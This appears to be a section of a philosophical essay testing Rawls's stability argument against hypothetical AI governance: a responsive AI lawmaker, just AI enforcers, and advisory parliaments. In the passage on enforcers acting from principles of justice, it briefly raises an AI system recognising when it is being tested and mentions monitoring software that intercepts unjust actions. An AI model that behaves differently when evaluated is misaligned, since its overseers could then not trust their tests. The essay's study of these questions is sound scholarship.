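Suppose that Clara looks after her disabled brother. The income guarantee treats them as a couple and pays them less than it would pay two people living apart. When she objects, the AI system examines her case and thousands like it, agrees that the rule is unfair, and publishes an amendment with its reasons the same day. It does this for everybody, and over the centuries its amendments bring the law closer to justice than any parliament's have. Assume too that the system is not capricious and that the controllers cannot interfere with it.

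The remaining objection to the regime is about who decides. Lazar illustrates it with the contact-tracing apps that governments wanted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps worked properly only with a protocol designed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. They may have weighed privacy against public health correctly, but Lazar objects that they made the decision for everyone when it belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

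Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, make the same distinction with the example of a magistrate who decides whether to grant bail. If Joe, who lives next to the court, were better than the magistrate at predicting who would abscond, that would be a reason to consult or appoint him, but it would not mean that he had been entitled to decide all along. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the fairness, accuracy or efficiency of automated decisions likewise does not settle who may hold power over the people affected. They are writing about systems that screen job applicants or assess defendants, and they think different kinds of power may need different kinds of authorisation, but a system that writes all of a country's laws would surely need some kind.

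Subjects could authorise the regime by voting. Clara would have had no part in a single vote held three hundred years ago. A vote every ten years that let subjects take the power back would mostly answer the complaint about who decides, but it would also give them the most important political liberty.

The AI system might instead try to justify its authority to her directly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe mutual justification as the mark of respect in Rawls's theory. On this view, respecting someone means accepting an obligation to justify one's actions to her in terms she could see as reasonable. The system does this for every rule it makes. It can also explain why it has the last word, by showing that people were poorer and less safe when they governed themselves. Clara can understand this reason and even believe it, but she is an adult, and it is the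 kind of reason a good guardian gives a child. The justification also goes only one way, since Clara can do no more than submit objections. Under a democratic constitution, other people would have to answer her because they might need her vote, and she would have to answer them when she proposed a rule of her own.

She may not even be able to follow the explanation. Rost distinguishes *opaque* reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from *incomprehensible* reasoning, which no human mind could follow even with full access to it. A judge's two-hundred-page opinion is hard work but comprehensible, because a patient reader can get through it. If a system governs better than people because it thinks in ways they cannot, restricting it to reasons people can understand may lose some of that benefit. That loss would not arise if the system's advantage came only from patience and speed,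 as with the one that read thousands of cases like Clara's in a morning.

The complaint about equality is weaker here than it was against the controllers. Clara and her neighbours are equal in that none of them has any political power, and if the AI system is only a machine, it is not clear that anybody ranks above her. Lazar doubts that a society that has handed its government to computer models is a society of equals. But the stronger objection to the responsive system is about self-determination, because people who could have settled the terms of their common life together have stopped doing so.

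### The assumption that nobody can dominate the rest

Rawls's own theory has an awkward gap here. In *A Theory of Justice*, he describes the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary, and in which questions of justice arise. Two of these are that resources are moderately scarce and that people have roughly similar powers, or at least that "no one among them can dominate the rest".

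Controllers with loyal machines or a governing AI system can dominate the rest. If we take the assumption literally, the subjects may have no claims of justice against either. Hume, from whom Rawls took much of this account, accepted a similar conclusion. He imagined creatures who were rational but so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", which is roughly how the controllers treat their subjects, but that we would not owe them justice.

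Pallikkathayil criticises Rawls's assumption, which is hard to defend as a condition on who can claim justice. Suppose ten people live on an island and one of them has a pistol with five bullets. He can frighten the other nine into working for him, though they could overpower him if they were willing to lose five lives. He clearly treats them unjustly. If he then finds four more bullets, they can no longer overpower him. It would be strange if finding the bullets meant he was no longer treating them unjustly.

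Rawls offers a better basis elsewhere in the same book, where he says that the capacity for *moral personality* is enough to entitle someone to equal justice. This capacity has two parts, a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, and Clara has both no matter how strong the machines are. Rough equality of power could then explain why people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate fairly, but it would not be the reason they ought to.

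This change affects what the stability test can be about, because AI enforcement could separate a sense of justice from self-interest. Among people of similar strength, the two often lead to the same choices, since anyone who tries to dominate the others can expect them to combine against him. Controllers backed by AI would gain nothing by offering their subjects equal terms, so they would offer them only if they thought their subjects had a claim to them. A Rawlsian who keeps the assumption of similar strength has to say that his theory does not apply to the test case. If he gives it up, he can say that Clara has a claim to share in cooperation as an equal, and that good treatment by people who deny this claim can never satisfy it.

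### Enforcers who act from principles of justice

The Kantian argument about lawmakers ended with a need for someone powerful who obeys the law without being forced to. AI enforcers with a sense of justice might fill that role. Stability would then rest on the right reasons, but they would be the enforcers' reasons rather than the citizens'.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have such a sense of justice even if it had no feelings. They ask whether AI systems could be *persons* in Rawls's political sense, which requires the two capacities that make up moral personality. They do not think current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will develop them by accident, but they think developers may soon be able to design systems that have them.

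The difficult part of their argument concerns motives. Rawls requires people to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to depend on something inside a person that a machine might lack. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we should look at what the requirement does in his theory. It separates committed citizens from those who comply while it suits them. What is wrong with the second group, they argue, is that their compliance is fragile, whatever it feels like to them. An AI system acts from principles of justice if it would keep to them across the full range of political circumstances, including those in which it would gain by defecting. Researchers could test this by putting the same system in the majority in some cases and in the minority in others, and checking whether it made the same decisions. They could also inspect its internal workings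 to find out whether the principles were really guiding it. (A clever system might recognise the test, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge.)

This account rightly excludes subjects who pay only because they fear a fine, but it may include too much. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that several mechanisms could take the place of a just motive, including software that monitors an AI agent and intercepts any unjust action it proposes. Suppose the controllers fitted Clara with a device that did the same to her. She would keep to the principles in every circumstance, even when she longed to break them, but it would be odd to say that she had acquired a sense of justice. Reliability therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a sense of justice, and evidence from a system's internal workings would have to show more than that the system was reliable.

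The account also bears on the stability test. If the only problem with strategic compliance were its fragility, the same might be true of imposed stability, and then an imposed order that could not break down would have nothing wrong with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not draw this conclusion, since they are writing about what agents are like, not what makes a social order acceptable. Rawls would have rejected it even if the sanctions enforcing the order always worked.

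Even enforcers with an undoubted sense of justice might not keep working for this regime. Rawls says a sense of justice makes people willing to work for just institutions and to reform existing ones when justice requires it, or at least not to oppose this. Enforcers who acted from Rawls's principles would notice that Clara had no vote and would try to get her one. If they were content to keep enforcing the law while she had no vote, they would be acting from other principles.

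The enforcers might restore elections and then stay on to protect them. Suppose that members of the larger of the two churches, who make up 80 per cent of the population, vote to close the smaller one, and the enforcers refuse to carry out the law because it violates freedom of worship. They are right to refuse, and they do so for the right reasons. The smaller church is as safe as it would be under an overlapping consensus, but its members know that four out of five of their neighbours would close it if they could. Under such a consensus, those neighbours would believe they had no right to close it. The members of the smaller church want that respect from their neighbours, and the enforcers cannot supply it.

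If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a just enforcer would also be a person with political standing, able to make claims on everybody else, though not necessarily for the same rights as a human being. This makes its position harder to justify. If the enforcers are persons, then some persons hold all the force in the country and others hold none, whereas one could say that nobody stood above Clara when the responsive AI system was only a machine. The enforcers may also have a complaint, because the controllers made them to do police work for centuries without asking them.

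So the enforcers' reasons can serve one purpose that citizens' reasons serve in Rawls's theory, which is to ensure that whoever has power can be trusted with it. This matters a great deal, and a society that had to choose between just enforcers and merely obedient ones should choose the just ones. But the enforcers' reasons cannot make it true that citizens accept the terms on which they live with one another.

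### Whether better results would make up for it

Many people would see nothing wrong with the responsive AI system. It met Clara's objection by the afternoon, and they may think that anyone who still complains about who met it is being fussy. Suppose the system prevents 50,000 early deaths a year that an elected parliament would have allowed. The people it saves, and their families, might not care much about mutual justification.

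This reply can mean that the subjects lose nothing, or that they lose something but gain more than enough to make up for it. We can separate these claims by comparing a democracy with a country under the responsive system that has the same levels of health, income, safety and happiness. Someone with no preference between them gives no weight to self-government, while someone who would choose the democracy agrees that the other country lacks something and disagrees with the Rawlsian only about how much it matters.

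Lazar accepts that good ends might sometimes outweigh his objections, as they may when a government takes emergency powers. But he adds that people needn't override an objection if they can meet it without giving up too much. The AI system could advise an elected parliament instead of replacing it. If the parliament followed nine tenths of its advice, and the benefits were in proportion, it would prevent 45,000 of the 50,000 deaths, so keeping self-government would mean 5,000 more deaths a year than if the system ruled.

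That is still a terrible loss, and the Rawlsian has no formula for deciding whether to accept it. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority over economic gains once conditions are reasonably favourable, but people who die lose their liberties too. A Rawlsian could say that 5,000 deaths were too many and that the parliament should give way. She would be admitting that political liberty can be outweighed, but she could still think it valuable.

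The advisory arrangement might also be hard to maintain. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of how likely an offender was to commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks judges can keep to this distinction as long as the software is at most modestly better than they are. If the AI system's advice were right 999 times in a thousand, a legislator who voted against it would find it hard to justify her vote to the public, and the parliament might end up approving whatever the system proposed.

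The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the results-based view a more careful form. He held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who wants to recover, for example, may have reason to trust a doctor about the dose without being able to check the chemistry. Rost considers this the most promising defence of government by AI, but argues that it leads to a regress. People need to assess the results for themselves, which requires good measures of how well things are going. If the system is vastly more capable than they are, perhaps only the system can judge whether those measures are good.

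The regress is a real problem for results such as whether people's lives have become more meaningful, but much less of one for deaths, which a clerk can count. Rost's argument also assumes an enormous gap in ability, whereas the responsive system might need only to be careful, fair and fast. A defender who relied on results that ordinary people can measure could therefore avoid most of the difficulty, but would have more trouble showing that nothing they cannot measure had got worse.

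### From a sense of loss to the purpose of the test

Someone who still feels that the responsive regime lacks something might draw a conclusion about Rawls:

1. The regime lasts, and it treats its subjects well.
2. It still lacks something that matters.
3. A society whose citizens willingly supported just institutions would have this thing.
4. So the purpose of the stability test is to secure this thing, and not merely to make sure that a just society lasts.

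This conclusion is harder to establish than it seems, because Rawls devised his stability test for conceptions of justice rather than for regimes. This regime was also unjust from the start, so its subjects may simply lack political liberty. In that case the regime fails Rawls's principles of justice, and we learn nothing about his stability test from the example.

A better example would be a country that had every liberty Rawls requires, including the vote, and lacked only its citizens' support. Such a country is hard to describe, because political liberty seems to need a fair amount of willing support for justice if it is to have much effect. If most citizens had no sense of justice, they would often vote for unjust laws, and the AI system would have to strike these down. Constitutional courts do this occasionally without making elections pointless, but if the system did it every week,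 voters would decide only the questions on which it would allow either answer.

The same problem affects the method of answering one complaint at a time. The method treats assurance, correction and equal standing as separate benefits, so that whatever is left after removing the first two is the real purpose of the test. But they may depend on one another. Suppose that assurance and equal standing are each worth 1 without the other, but 5 together. Removing either one from the pair loses 4. The two losses add up to 8, more than the pair was worth, so neither loss can be the share that one benefit contributes. If the cooperation argument is right, there is a reason to expect this dependence, because the same sense of justice enables citizens who act together from shared principles to rely on one another, correct their institutions and treat one another as equals.

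The second step is also open to doubt, because readers may feel uneasy about the responsive system because they do not believe it is safe, whatever the example stipulates. Researchers could test this by describing the regime to many people and asking how much it lacks compared with an equally prosperous democracy, and then how likely they think the AI system is to go wrong. If people who accepted that the system was safe thought the regime lacked little, the unease would mostly be distrust, and the example would be evidence about assurance after all.

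People who feel no loss when they consider the example have no reason to accept the second step. The Rawlsian feels a loss because she already thinks that free and equal people should jointly decide the terms of their common life. Asking the subjects would not settle the matter either. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives, and after three hundred years hardly anyone in Clara's country could imagine living without the machines.
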